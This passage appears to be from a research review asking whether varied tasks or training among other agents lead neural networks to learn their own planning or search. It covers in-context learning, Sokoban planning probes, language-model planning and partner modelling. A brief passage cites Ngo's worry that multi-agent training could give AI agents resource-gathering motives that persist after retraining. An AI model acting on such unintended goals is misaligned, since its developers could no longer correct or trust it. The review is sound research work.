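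In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) use this set-up with partners in a cooking game. At the start of each episode, they randomly draw the partner's traits, such as how fast it does each kitchen job, and its policy (its rule for choosing actions) then stays fixed. To the learner, the partner is one more hidden feature of the task, so we could equally describe this training as multi-agent or as an example of task diversity.

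Inferring a hidden z is not always worthwhile. If z is the same in every episode, the network can memorise what to do. If z changes at every step, anything the network has inferred is already out of date. Hahn and colleagues make the same point about animals. Reducing uncertainty is valuable to them only when their surroundings are neither highly predictable nor highly unpredictable. Inference is also pointless if the same action is best whatever z is.

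A network can infer z without learned optimization. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that when there are few possible tasks, a learner can store the best policy for each one and avoid explicit planning. A network trained on ten mazes might work out which maze it is in from the first few turns and then follow a stored route. Storing answers becomes harder as the number of possible mazes grows, which is the main reason to expect that task diversity could favour search. The same reasoning applies to co-players, since a network that meets three types of opponent can store a response to each.

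### Co-players that learn

The equivalence fails when the co-player is also learning. A tree bears fruit at the same rate whether or not the monkey visits it, but a companion that steals food may wait until the monkey looks away once the monkey starts guarding it. In symbols:

fixed task: next z = z

learning co-player: next z = f(z, what the learner did)

The distribution p(z) also shifts between episodes, because training keeps changing the co-player's weights. A strategy that worked a thousand games ago may now fail. But the learner can benefit from changing z as well as inferring it.

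Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. They first trained a network against randomly chosen opponents with fixed strategies. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The network learned to identify an opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. The researchers then froze this network's weights and trained a second network against it. The second network learned to exploit the first one's adaptation, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

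Weis and colleagues produced cooperation more directly by having networks play half their games against fixed strategies and half against other learners. Networks ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner or were told what kind of opponent they faced. One of the two training methods had built-in planning, in that it simulated possible continuations before choosing a move. Networks trained with the other method, which had no built-in planning, also learned to cooperate, so the result is not evidence of learned optimization.

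Whether the surroundings respond to the learner is a separate question from whether they are social:

| | Does not respond to the learner | Responds to the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Non-social | Fruit trees; randomly generated mazes | Prey that evolve to escape; mazes that get harder as the network improves |
| Social | Partners with fixed policies | Rivals that learn; self-play |

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give the example of cheetahs and their prey, each of which selects for greater speed in the other. Catching prey falls under the ecological hypothesis, so Humphrey's ratchet can also operate outside the social group. If what matters is whether the environment responds, comparing "social" with "non-social" training could miss it.

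### Varying the partner or the environment

Developers can vary the environment and the co-players independently, whereas primates that live in larger groups often have to travel further for food. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, compared two kinds of training for cooperation:

many partners: maximise the average over partners of score(partner, learner, one environment)

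many environments: maximise the average over environments of score(learner, copy of learner, environment)

In their simplest game, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward when they occupy different green squares. A pair that always trains together in one layout settles on a habit, such as the red agent going up and the blue agent going down. In this game, z is the partner's habit. If an agent then meets a partner with the opposite habit, both may head for the same square.

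Jha and colleagues tested agents with unfamiliar partners. Agents that had trained in many layouts, always with copies of themselves, scored 0.931 in a new layout, where an agent that responded perfectly would have scored 0.955. These agents did better than agents that had trained with many partners in the test layout itself.

So variety in the environment can improve how an agent deals with new partners, but the agent need not infer anything about them. The new partners were trained by the same method from different random starting weights, so they may all have learned similar ways of coordinating. Jha and colleagues attribute the improvement to general norms of cooperation.

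### Brain size and network size

The main mismatch between the two cases concerns size. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that a brain of size n brings an animal a benefit of B × ln n and uses energy worth c × n. The brain grows until a little more of it adds as much cost as benefit, which happens when

n = B / c

If the environment becomes twice as rewarding for clever animals, B doubles and so does brain size. Halving c also doubles brain size, so the expensive brain hypothesis matters when interpreting a large brain.

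The developer usually fixes n at the start of training, so B and c have no effect on it. Even a perfect explanation of why primate brains grew would therefore not tell us what a network of a given size computes, unless we also had evidence about what the extra brain tissue does.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compare neurons with a network's parameters. They note that adding parameters has been central to recent progress in AI, and take this as one reason to think that larger brains made our ancestors more intelligent. This supports a link between size and ability in both cases, but is little evidence about which environments lead a network to plan.

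Ngo's 2020 post *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* proposed a thought experiment that is closer to AI training. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can. In the thought experiment, an animal species is given as many neurons as humans have, but its brain gets no heavier and needs no energy to run. Its body stays the same, and only the organisation and contents of its brain can evolve. Ngo expected almost any species to gain abilities useful in its own way of life, but doubted that most could do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws within a hundred million years or so. Many animals are too solitary to benefit much from language, for example, or have bodies unsuited to complex tools.

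Nobody can run this experiment on animals, and Ngo's answer is a guess. But the thought experiment removes the energy problem and isolates the environment's effect on a brain of fixed size, which is the effect we want to understand in networks.

AI training still resembles evolution in some ways. Developers build larger networks when they expect the extra performance to justify the expense. Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and training can make that reasoning longer, so a hard task can increase the computation a model uses without adding parameters. Many training methods also penalise complicated solutions. Ngo suggests that the limited storage capacity of DNA might similarly have pushed animals away from narrow solutions.

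The comparison between brains and networks also assumes that an episode resembles an animal's lifetime, and that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, favours the same kinds of solution as natural selection.

### What AI researchers have inferred from evolution

Several AI researchers have used human evolution to argue for social training. According to *An observation on self play*, a LessWrong forum post, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued in 2017 that once our ancestors' main threat was other humans instead of lions, slightly more intelligent individuals did better in the tribe, and intelligence grew rapidly. He joked that at least one scientific paper supported this account. In AI, he argued, the equivalent would be self-play.

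By November 2025 Sutskever was more doubtful about self-play. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that its earlier forms were "too narrow" and developed only certain skills, such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. He thought the idea was still used in related methods, such as having one model look for mistakes in another's work.

Ngo's *Multi-agent safety*, also from 2020, made a more cautious case. It cited human evolution as a good reason to take autocurricula seriously as a possible route to AGI. In an autocurriculum, agents keep setting one another new challenges. Agents competing for virtual food, for instance, might learn to communicate and form coalitions. Here food provides the reward and other agents provide much of the difficulty, so the example doesn't favour a purely social explanation. Ngo also noted that a complex environment with a single agent could play a similar role.

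He worried that agents might acquire motives that were useful throughout such training, such as gathering resources, and keep them after developers retrained them for ordinary work. In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), he listed multi-agent training as potentially one of the most likely and most dangerous ways to build AGI, although he did not believe that all eight claims were true as stated.

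Ngo's post on environments explains why human evolution is weak evidence about how easily intelligence arises. Only intelligent beings can ask the question, so they will always find that their ancestors' environment produced intelligence, however rare such environments are. For the same reason, human evolution can show at most that multi-agent training is a possible route to intelligence. Ngo lists features that may have helped our ancestors, including large groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, long childhoods, teaching and dexterous fingers. If intelligence required most of these together, reproducing only the large groups might achieve little.

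In the comments, Ngo agreed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had made him think the training environment mattered less than he had supposed. Language models have since become far more capable, and *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (2025) says their standard training still involves only a single agent. General ability therefore does not seem to require training among other agents, although the text that language models learn from is a product of human social life. The paper argues that single-agent training may not teach a model to deal well with others, because what counts as good behaviour depends on the partner.

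Karpathy saw merit in both explanations. He argued that unpredictable environments favour learning within a lifetime, because evolution can't prepare an animal for them, and that competition also drove intelligence. In October 2025 he thought nobody had convincingly applied self-play to language models. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a self-play method in which one model plays every role in a conversation. But Willison also quotes Karpathy as hesitant to take inspiration from animal brains, because language models learn by imitating human data and not through evolution.

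Evans and colleagues make the strongest claim for social life. They write that primate intelligence scaled with group size, "not habitat difficulty", and cite only Dunbar's 1998 paper. Later studies do not support such a sharp contrast, since diet and home range predict primate brain size at least as well as group size in many analyses. The paper's evidence from AI also does not show that social training is necessary. They report that when training rewards only correct answers, language models start to produce reasoning that reads like an argument among several people. If so, conversational reasoning can emerge without co-players, perhaps because the models were trained on so many human conversations.

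Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues make an argument that depends less on evidence from primates. An agent alone in a small, unchanging world settles into a routine and stops having new experiences to learn from, whereas other agents can keep changing its world. The researchers acknowledge that existing multi-agent methods also tend to settle into routines.

### How much the animal evidence can support

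Animals can show that a route to intelligence is possible, and a single exception can refute the claim that some condition is necessary. Octopuses behave flexibly without living in groups, so flexible behaviour does not require group living. Learned optimization might still require it, because an animal can solve a problem without comparing possible actions.

The animal evidence can also suggest what to vary in an experiment. Hahn and colleagues argue that companions are demanding mainly when they differ and their interests conflict. If so, adding more copies of the same co-player should have little effect. When Weis and colleagues removed variety among opponents, they found defection, which fits this prediction, though the result comes from one simple game.

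We can't tell from the animal evidence how likely a given kind of training is to produce learned optimization, or whether varied tasks matter more than other agents, because the correlations are too inconsistent. Experiments that vary the tasks and the other agents separately, and then examine what the networks compute, should count for more than any ranking of the evolutionary pressures on primates.

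## Does varying the task lead networks to learn their own optimization?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argued that varied environments favour mesa-optimizers, its term for trained networks that themselves search for solutions, because such a network can reuse one search routine instead of storing an answer for every task. Later experiments partly support this argument. Networks trained on enough different tasks stop relying on stored answers, but they don't always learn to search instead.

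### The cost of storing answers

Suppose each maze has 30 junctions with two ways out of each, so that a stored route takes 30 bits of information. Suppose also that a routine for searching any maze takes 3,000 bits and the rule of always keeping a wall on the right takes 20. With these invented figures, the cost in bits is:

| Number of mazes | Stored routes | Search routine | Right-hand rule |
|---|---|---|---|
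| 1 | 30 | 3,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 | 20 |

Beyond 100 mazes, a search procedure takes less space than stored solutions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a single maze could favour search if it is long enough. In this example, the maze would need more than 3,000 junctions.

These savings matter only if training favours compact solutions. A large network may have enough room for stored routes and gain nothing by using less of it. Hubinger and colleagues still expect some pressure towards compactness, because networks tend to fit simple functions and developers often penalise large weights.

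They also have an argument about the effort of training. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options, so picking one route out of eight takes three bits. Training supplies P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on building a network that can do x bits of optimization for itself whenever it runs, and divides the rest among N mazes. Each maze then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

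Only the first term shrinks as mazes are added, because the network can apply all of its search to whichever maze it is in. Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 mazes, the best value of x is 5, and the network's search supplies 5 of about 1,000 bits per maze. With 100 mazes, it supplies 50 of 125 bits. With 200, it is best to spend all of the training on building the search.

Hubinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evolution. A plant's responses stay simple because selection has to tune them for a wide range of conditions, whereas an animal with a brain can work out a response to the conditions it meets. This argument for flexible brains doesn't depend on group living, although varied companions could add to the variety of conditions.

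Varying the task does not favour search if one simple rule works every time. If the right-hand rule solves all the mazes, adding more of them makes no difference unless the reward also depends on taking a short route. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe, which simple rules can play perfectly. Their formula assumes that each maze needs a completely different policy, which is false when one rule solves them all. Variety also doesn't help if the right answers are random, because no routine can work them out and the network can only store them.

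Even where search would improve performance, training may not produce it. Search takes time on every run, so a penalty on computing time favours rules worked out in advance. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, so it may never produce a search routine if a partial one is useless. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

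### From stored tasks to new ones

The clearest tests of the effect of task variety involve in-context learning, in which a network learns a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Most of these tests use transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. Each task mixed up the pixels in its own way and reassigned the labels, so a 3 might be labelled a 7. A transformer saw a series of labelled images and had to label the next one.

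When the network had few training tasks, it memorised them all, and the examples made no difference. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which familiar task it faced. It needed at least 8,192 training tasks before it also improved on new ones. After 99 examples, it correctly labelled 74% of digits and 62% of clothing images from a collection it had never trained on. Ordinary gradient descent on the same examples reached 70% and 51%.

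In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose a problem for which they could calculate exactly what predictions storing and solving would produce. In each task, a hidden list of eight coefficients turned inputs into outputs, with some noise. The transformer saw up to 16 inputs and had to predict the output for each from the examples before it.

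The best strategy for the training tasks alone is to compare every stored list of coefficients with the examples, then average the lists, giving most weight to those that fit best. The best strategy for all possible tasks is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line to noisy data. With a single coefficient, its formula is

estimate = Σxy / (Σx² + noise variance)

Suppose the training tasks had slopes of 1 and 3, and a new task has a slope of 5. After the examples (1, 5) and (2, 10), the storing strategy gives a slope of almost exactly 3, the closest slope it has stored. Ridge regression, with a noise variance of 0.25, gives 25 / 5.25, or about 4.8.

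With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the storing strategy. As the number of tasks grew, its behaviour moved towards ridge regression, with a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below the threshold, longer training on the same tasks made the transformer less like ridge regression. Above the threshold, it became more like ridge regression with longer training, even though storing would have given a lower error on the training tasks.

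The threshold moved roughly as the storage argument predicts. It fell when Raventós and colleagues penalised large weights, and in a small network it rose when they added capacity. But widening the layers of a larger network made no difference.

Later studies disagree about whether the threshold persists with longer training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that networks above it also kept moving closer to the memorising strategy, in some settings faster than they approached the general one. Enough training might therefore bring memorisation back. But *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found that the time a network took to memorise its tasks grew ever more steeply as the number of tasks approached about 7,000. If that trend holds, networks trained on more tasks than this would never switch to memorisation.

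The number of tasks is also only one measure of variety. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much of the space of possible tasks the training covered. They found a similar transition, from networks that could learn only tasks like those in training to networks that could learn any task in the space. Training on a million nearly identical mazes may therefore do less to produce this transition than training on a thousand very different ones.

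None of these results shows that the networks optimize. Ridge regression gives the coefficients that minimise a measure of error, but a formula can produce them directly, without comparing candidates. The storing strategy is arguably closer to learned optimization because it checks every stored task against the examples, but it averages the tasks instead of picking one. A network that crosses the threshold becomes more general, but it may not have switched from rules to search. Raventós and colleagues compared the network's predictions with those of the two strategies and did not study how the network produced them.

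### Gradient descent inside a transformer

To find out how such networks work, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023). In the simplest sequences, one hidden rule turns each item into the next, and the rule differs between sequences. They proposed that the transformer builds a small model of each sequence as it reads and improves this model by gradient descent, the method also used to train the transformer itself.

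If each item is a number and the rule is to multiply by a, the error to reduce is

error = ½ Σ (next item − a × current item)²

and each step changes a to

new a = a − step size × slope of the error

Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4 and *a* starts at 0, with a step size of 0.1. The slope of the error is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4), or −10, so the first step raises *a* to 1 and the predicted next item is 4. The second step raises *a* to 1.5 and the prediction to 6, and the third raises them to 1.75 and 7. Further steps bring the prediction closer to the right answer, 8.

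In a simplified transformer with one layer, the trained weights carried out almost exactly one such step. Deeper transformers seemed to use a variant that also transforms the inputs, and the errors of a seven-layer transformer closely matched those of seven steps of this variant. Probes also predicted the next item more accurately from the activity of later layers, as expected if each layer improved the prediction.

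If this account is right, the networks do optimize, because they improve a description of the sequence by reducing an internal measure of prediction error. Safety researchers worry most about optimization that chooses actions to bring about an outcome, and these networks do not do that. The study looked for a mechanism and did not test how much task variety was needed to produce it.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubted that gradient descent explains in-context learning in real language models. An earlier theoretical construction by von Oswald's group required some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, but those in the language model LLaMa-7B have far fewer zeros. Standard gradient descent also gives the same result regardless of the order of the examples, but LLaMa's answers changed when the researchers reordered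 eight examples. They also objected that the earlier experiments had trained networks explicitly to learn from examples. Von Oswald and colleagues partly answered this objection by training networks only to predict the next item in a sequence, but the sequences were still artificial.

A network running a general fitting algorithm should also cope with unusual data, but several experiments suggest that transformers do not. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) found that a 12-layer transformer trained to fit equations did poorly, unlike gradient descent, when the targets came from an unfamiliar distribution. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that near-perfect performance collapses abruptly after a moderate change in the data. As recently as July 2026, *In-context learning of closed form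 solution to simple linear regression task* described the experimental evidence that networks learn gradient descent through training as unclear.

The close match in one-layer networks is hard to dismiss, but it may not extend to larger networks, which seem to learn procedures that work well within the range of their training but badly outside it. Training on varied tasks can therefore teach a network to solve new problems without teaching it an algorithm that works on every problem of the same kind.

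### An agent that adapts to new worlds

All of these networks make predictions, but DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) tested the effect of variety on an agent that acts, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, trained in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many had hidden rules, such as a third object replacing two others when those two came close together. During training, AdA had up to six attempts at each task and kept its memory between attempts.

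With more attempts, AdA's score improved on more than 80% of new tasks. On 30 tasks the researchers designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players. It tried combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently.

Agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on 200 million, and the larger of the two networks tested benefited more from the extra tasks. Agents also learned much more when an automatic curriculum chose tasks at the edge of their ability than when tasks were picked at random.

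This is good evidence that variety favours adaptation, but it doesn't show that AdA searches. The evidence is behavioural, and a learned rule such as "try new combinations, then repeat whatever worked" might produce the same behaviour. AdA also failed a task that human players could do, in which it had to use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training, so its ability to adapt still depended on what it had practised. Because its training algorithm required it to predict rewards and actions several steps ahead, researchers could not attribute any planning they found inside AdA to task variety alone.

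### A network that learned to plan by itself

The strongest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle game with no other agents. The training was model-free, meaning the network had no built-in planning procedure or model of how the game works. The network's three layers ran three times before each move, and each layer kept 32 numbers for every square of the board.

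The researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if at all. Each probe multiplied a square's 32 numbers by a separate list of weights for each possible answer, and picked the answer with the highest total. Probes that read the network's activity did much better than probes that read only the board, so the network itself must have been computing these future moves.

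Together, the probes' predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves at the start, the probes' predictions grew more accurate, as if the network were using the time to improve its plan.

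A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans and watched what the player did. To make the network represent answer k for a square, they added the probe's weights for that answer:

new activity = old activity + probe's weights for k

They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the weights for "never" at the squares on the short route, and the weights for the long route's direction at its start. The intervention succeeded if the player solved the level by the long route. The table shows how often this happened, compared with adding random weights of similar size.

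| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This shows that the plans influenced the player's moves. The evidence that the network evaluated its plans was weaker because it came mostly from examples of individual levels.

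Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filled much of that gap in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by examining the weights of another network with the same design. The network kept 96 numbers for each square, 59 of which recorded parts of planned routes. Erasing what those 59 carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 11%.

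Taufeeque and colleagues also saw how the weights built a plan. The weights extend a route one square at a time, straight ahead if possible and otherwise round a corner. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last steps, so that another route can grow. Where two routes conflict, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains. The researchers found similar weights in four other trained networks. Strengthening the weights that extend routes let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level.

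This fits the definition of learned optimization fairly well, since the network develops competing routes and keeps the stronger. Hubinger and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring an explicitly represented objective. The network does represent where the targets are, but whether that counts as an objective is debatable.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides a partial check on the original findings. Du and Chung gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it planned. The agents had no access to the published answers, but rediscovered 8.33 of 11 findings on average. They missed that the network searches in both directions, and were better at finding representations of future moves than at using them to change the network's behaviour.

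A network can learn to plan in Sokoban without any other agent present, so multi-agent training is not necessary for learned optimization. Whether task variety is the cause is unknown, because the network trained on many levels and neither Bush's team nor Taufeeque's compared it with one trained on only a few. The main cause may have been that mistakes in Sokoban are often irreversible, which rewards looking ahead. The network's design may also have helped, because its memory has the same layout as the board and the network runs several times before each move. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different kind of network, and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

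The regression experiments varied the number of tasks and the Sokoban experiments looked for search, but neither did both. One way to settle the question would be to train identical networks on ten, a thousand and a million Sokoban levels, then look for plans inside each network.

### Planning inside language models

Language models train on extremely varied text, so they may be a good place to look for learned planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn that it is easy to see planning where there is none. For example, a probe could predict the later output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though such a model needs no plan. They count a model as planning only if it represents a future word or idea, and that representation both causes the model to produce the word or idea later and shapes the words leading up to it.

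One of their tests was to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". They studied versions of the open model Qwen-3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them were good at producing "a", the more common answer. The two smallest never chose "an", while the largest chose it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

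Inside the models, the researchers found features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) that represented "accountant" before the model wrote "a" or "an". Switching these features off made the model less likely to choose "an". When a model had failed to choose "an", strengthening the features made it much more likely to do so, even in some of the smaller models.

Longer plans were rarer. When completing rhyming couplets, the Qwen models often chose a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. An earlier study found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did both. Given a first line about grabbing a carrot, it represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line about hunger that led up to it. All these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the weak results for Qwen are little evidence of what current models do.

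These experiments show that a model can prepare for a future word, but not that it searched for that word by comparing several candidates and choosing the best. Hanna and Ameisen varied the size of the model but not the variety of its training, so their results can't show whether variety encourages planning.

Developers can also teach language models to search. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Searchformer, which learned to imitate A\*, a standard search algorithm, on Sokoban puzzles and then to solve them in fewer steps. Another model learned to reflect, act and explore alternatives, first through training on the format and then through reinforcement learning. Searchformer started with a planning method that people had designed, unlike Bush's network, which had to discover one, so its success is not evidence that varied tasks lead a network to invent search.

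## Do agents trained with others learn to model them, and do they plan with the model?

The Sokoban network learned to plan in an environment with no other agents. A network that trains with other agents has to plan for their behaviour too, because the result of each move depends on what they do next. Humphrey thought that social animals handle this with a decision tree of moves and replies. A network could do the same by forming a model of its co-player and then searching over the co-player's possible replies. AI researchers call the modelling step opponent modelling, or partner modelling when the agents cooperate. It means representing another agent's goals, abilities or policy to predict or influence that agent.

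Networks can learn to model others even when nobody designs them to. There is much less evidence that they learn to plan with the model.

### Four findings that are easy to confuse

Suppose two agents compete for fruit. One patch holds six pieces and another holds four, and agents that choose the same patch split it equally. Bold rivals go to the large patch 90% of the time, whatever the learner does. Timid rivals always go wherever the learner doesn't. After training a network on this game, researchers might report any of four findings:

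| Finding | What it means here | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | The learner picks the small patch against bold rivals and the large one against timid rivals | Compare its behaviour with different rivals |
| Readable information | Its internal activity differs between bold and timid rivals | Train a probe to tell which rival it faces |
| Causal use | That activity affects which patch it picks | Change the activity and see whether the choice changes |
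| Search | It predicts the rival's reply to each of its moves and compares the results | Find the predicted replies, change them and see whether the choice changes to match |

A network that searches would calculate something like

value of a move = Σ (probability of each reply × result of the move and that reply)

Against a bold rival, the large patch is worth 3.3 pieces (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6) and the small one 3.8 (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4). Against a timid rival, the large patch is worth 6 and the small one 4.

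But a network could make the same choices by following a rule, such as going to the small patch if the rival is bold. Its behaviour would adapt to the rival, a probe could detect the rival's type, and changing that information inside the network would change its move. The network would have a useful model of its rival without ever comparing two moves, so only search is clear evidence of learned optimization.

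### Learning about a partner in the kitchen

Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether partner modelling emerges in the cooking game Overcooked, where two agents share a small kitchen and earn a joint reward for each soup they serve. The learner was a recurrent network, which carries some of its activity from one step to the next as a memory. Its training was model-free and rewarded only progress with the soup, and nothing in its design explicitly required it to predict its partner.

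Each partner could prepare ingredients or serve soup, and the researchers varied how long it had to wait between actions in each job. The learner was not given these delays, but it had an extra action that set the partner's job. It could therefore serve more soup if it learned which job each partner did faster.

The researchers compared this learner with three others. The first had no memory, the second always trained with the same partner, and the third trained with varied partners but could not choose their jobs. The third learner's partner changed jobs halfway through, so the learner could still observe it doing both.

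The full version of the learner adapted to its partners. It served more soup than the versions without memory or with only one training partner, and it was better at giving partners the job they did faster. The researchers tested it with partners it had not met in training, although two of the five delays in the test had also occurred in training. In another test, they replaced a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients with one that was fast at serving. Soup production recovered as the learner gave the new partner the serving job.

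The team then trained probes to read the partner's speeds from the learner's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers, but they improved as the learner spent time with its partner. They were most accurate for the learner that had met varied partners and could direct them. They were less accurate for the learner that had trained with only one partner, and least accurate for the learner that could not direct its partners.

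To form a clear partner model, the learner therefore needed both varied partners and a way to use what it learned about them. Similarly, when the researchers made the learner itself faster at the kitchen jobs, it needed its partner less and settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities.

The probe results may have another explanation, though. A learner that gives its partner the job the partner does faster may also remember which job it assigned, so a probe could decode the partner's speeds from the learner's own decisions. The learner without influence made no such decisions, which may account for part of the difference. The researchers also kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so an average run might produce a weaker partner model.

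In their final experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues used learners that could see only the square they stood on and what they were holding. Some partners prepared ingredients reliably, and others acted almost at random. Learners trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. The paper calls this partner modelling too, but the scores alone show only that the learners adapted. A learner could do well by fetching ingredients itself whenever it tried to collect soup and found none.

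The kitchen experiments provide good evidence that the learner adapts to its partner and that its memory contains readable information about the partner. They don't show that the learner uses this information to assign jobs, because the researchers did not change its memory to see whether it would assign a different job. Even if that change did alter the assignment, the learner could be using a simple rule, such as giving the partner whichever job the partner has done faster so far.

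### Reading information and using it

A probe can find information that the network did not learn to store. A recurrent network's memory changes with everything it observes, so even one with random weights keeps some trace of its co-player. To control for this, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same probe to trained and untrained networks. In simplified poker, a chase game and a foraging game, the probe was better at identifying the agent's opponent from the trained networks. In poker it stayed near chance on the untrained network, so nearly all the information it found in the trained network came from training. An untrained network is a stricter control than the random numbers that Mon-Williams and colleagues used.

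The choice of comparison also matters in *IRumAI* (2026), which describes a network that plays the card game rummy. A probe read the opponent's hidden cards from the network more accurately than card counting did. When each method picked the 13 cards most likely to be in the opponent's hand, the probe correctly identified 9.9 percentage points more of the hand. The network may have learned to infer the hand from the cards its opponent picked up and discarded. But some of the advantage may come from the probe's own training, because the probe could learn from thousands of games which cards these opponents tended to keep, while the card-counting method treated all unseen cards as equally likely.

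Information that probes can read from a network may also have little effect on what the network does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a language model that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. Before the model began to reason, probes detected without error whether it held the key, even in situations they had not been trained on. Editing such representations had only a limited effect on the model's moves, but replacing its written reasoning with its reasoning from another situation redirected them strongly. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way.

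That grid had no other agents, but *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found a similar gap in a language model trained on a two-player board game. A probe could always read whose turn it was, but pushing the model's activity from "X to move" towards "O to move" did not by itself determine the move. Failed edits like this show why a successful probe is not enough to establish that a model uses the information. They don't prove that the model ignores it, since it may use another copy stored elsewhere.

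The clearest evidence that a network's model of other agents affects its output comes from networks that predict agents' behavior but don't act themselves. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in sequences produced by two simple simulated agents that reacted to each other's latest actions. Each agent had hidden internal states. To predict well, the transformer needed a belief about each agent, meaning a probability for each of the agent's possible states.

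The transformer could keep one joint belief about every combination of states, or a separate belief about each agent. If the first agent has R states, and the second has S states and X possible actions, the two options require this many numbers:

joint belief: R × S × X − 1

separate beliefs: R + S × X − 2

With three states each and two actions, the joint belief takes 17 numbers and the separate beliefs take 7. The transformers learned separate beliefs, which probes could read almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. This moved the prediction about 98% of the way to the correct one for the new belief, although this kind of editing did not work for every pair of agents they tried.

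So a network can learn separate models of interacting agents and rely on them, without a designer building those models in. But these transformers chose no moves and could not affect the agents they observed, so planning would have served no purpose.

### When designers build the model in

Most research on opponent modelling has given the network a dedicated component for the task. In 2016, He He and colleagues added a second network that represented the opponent's strategy using hand-chosen features. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues explicitly trained one component to represent another agent's lasting character and a second to represent its current state of mind.

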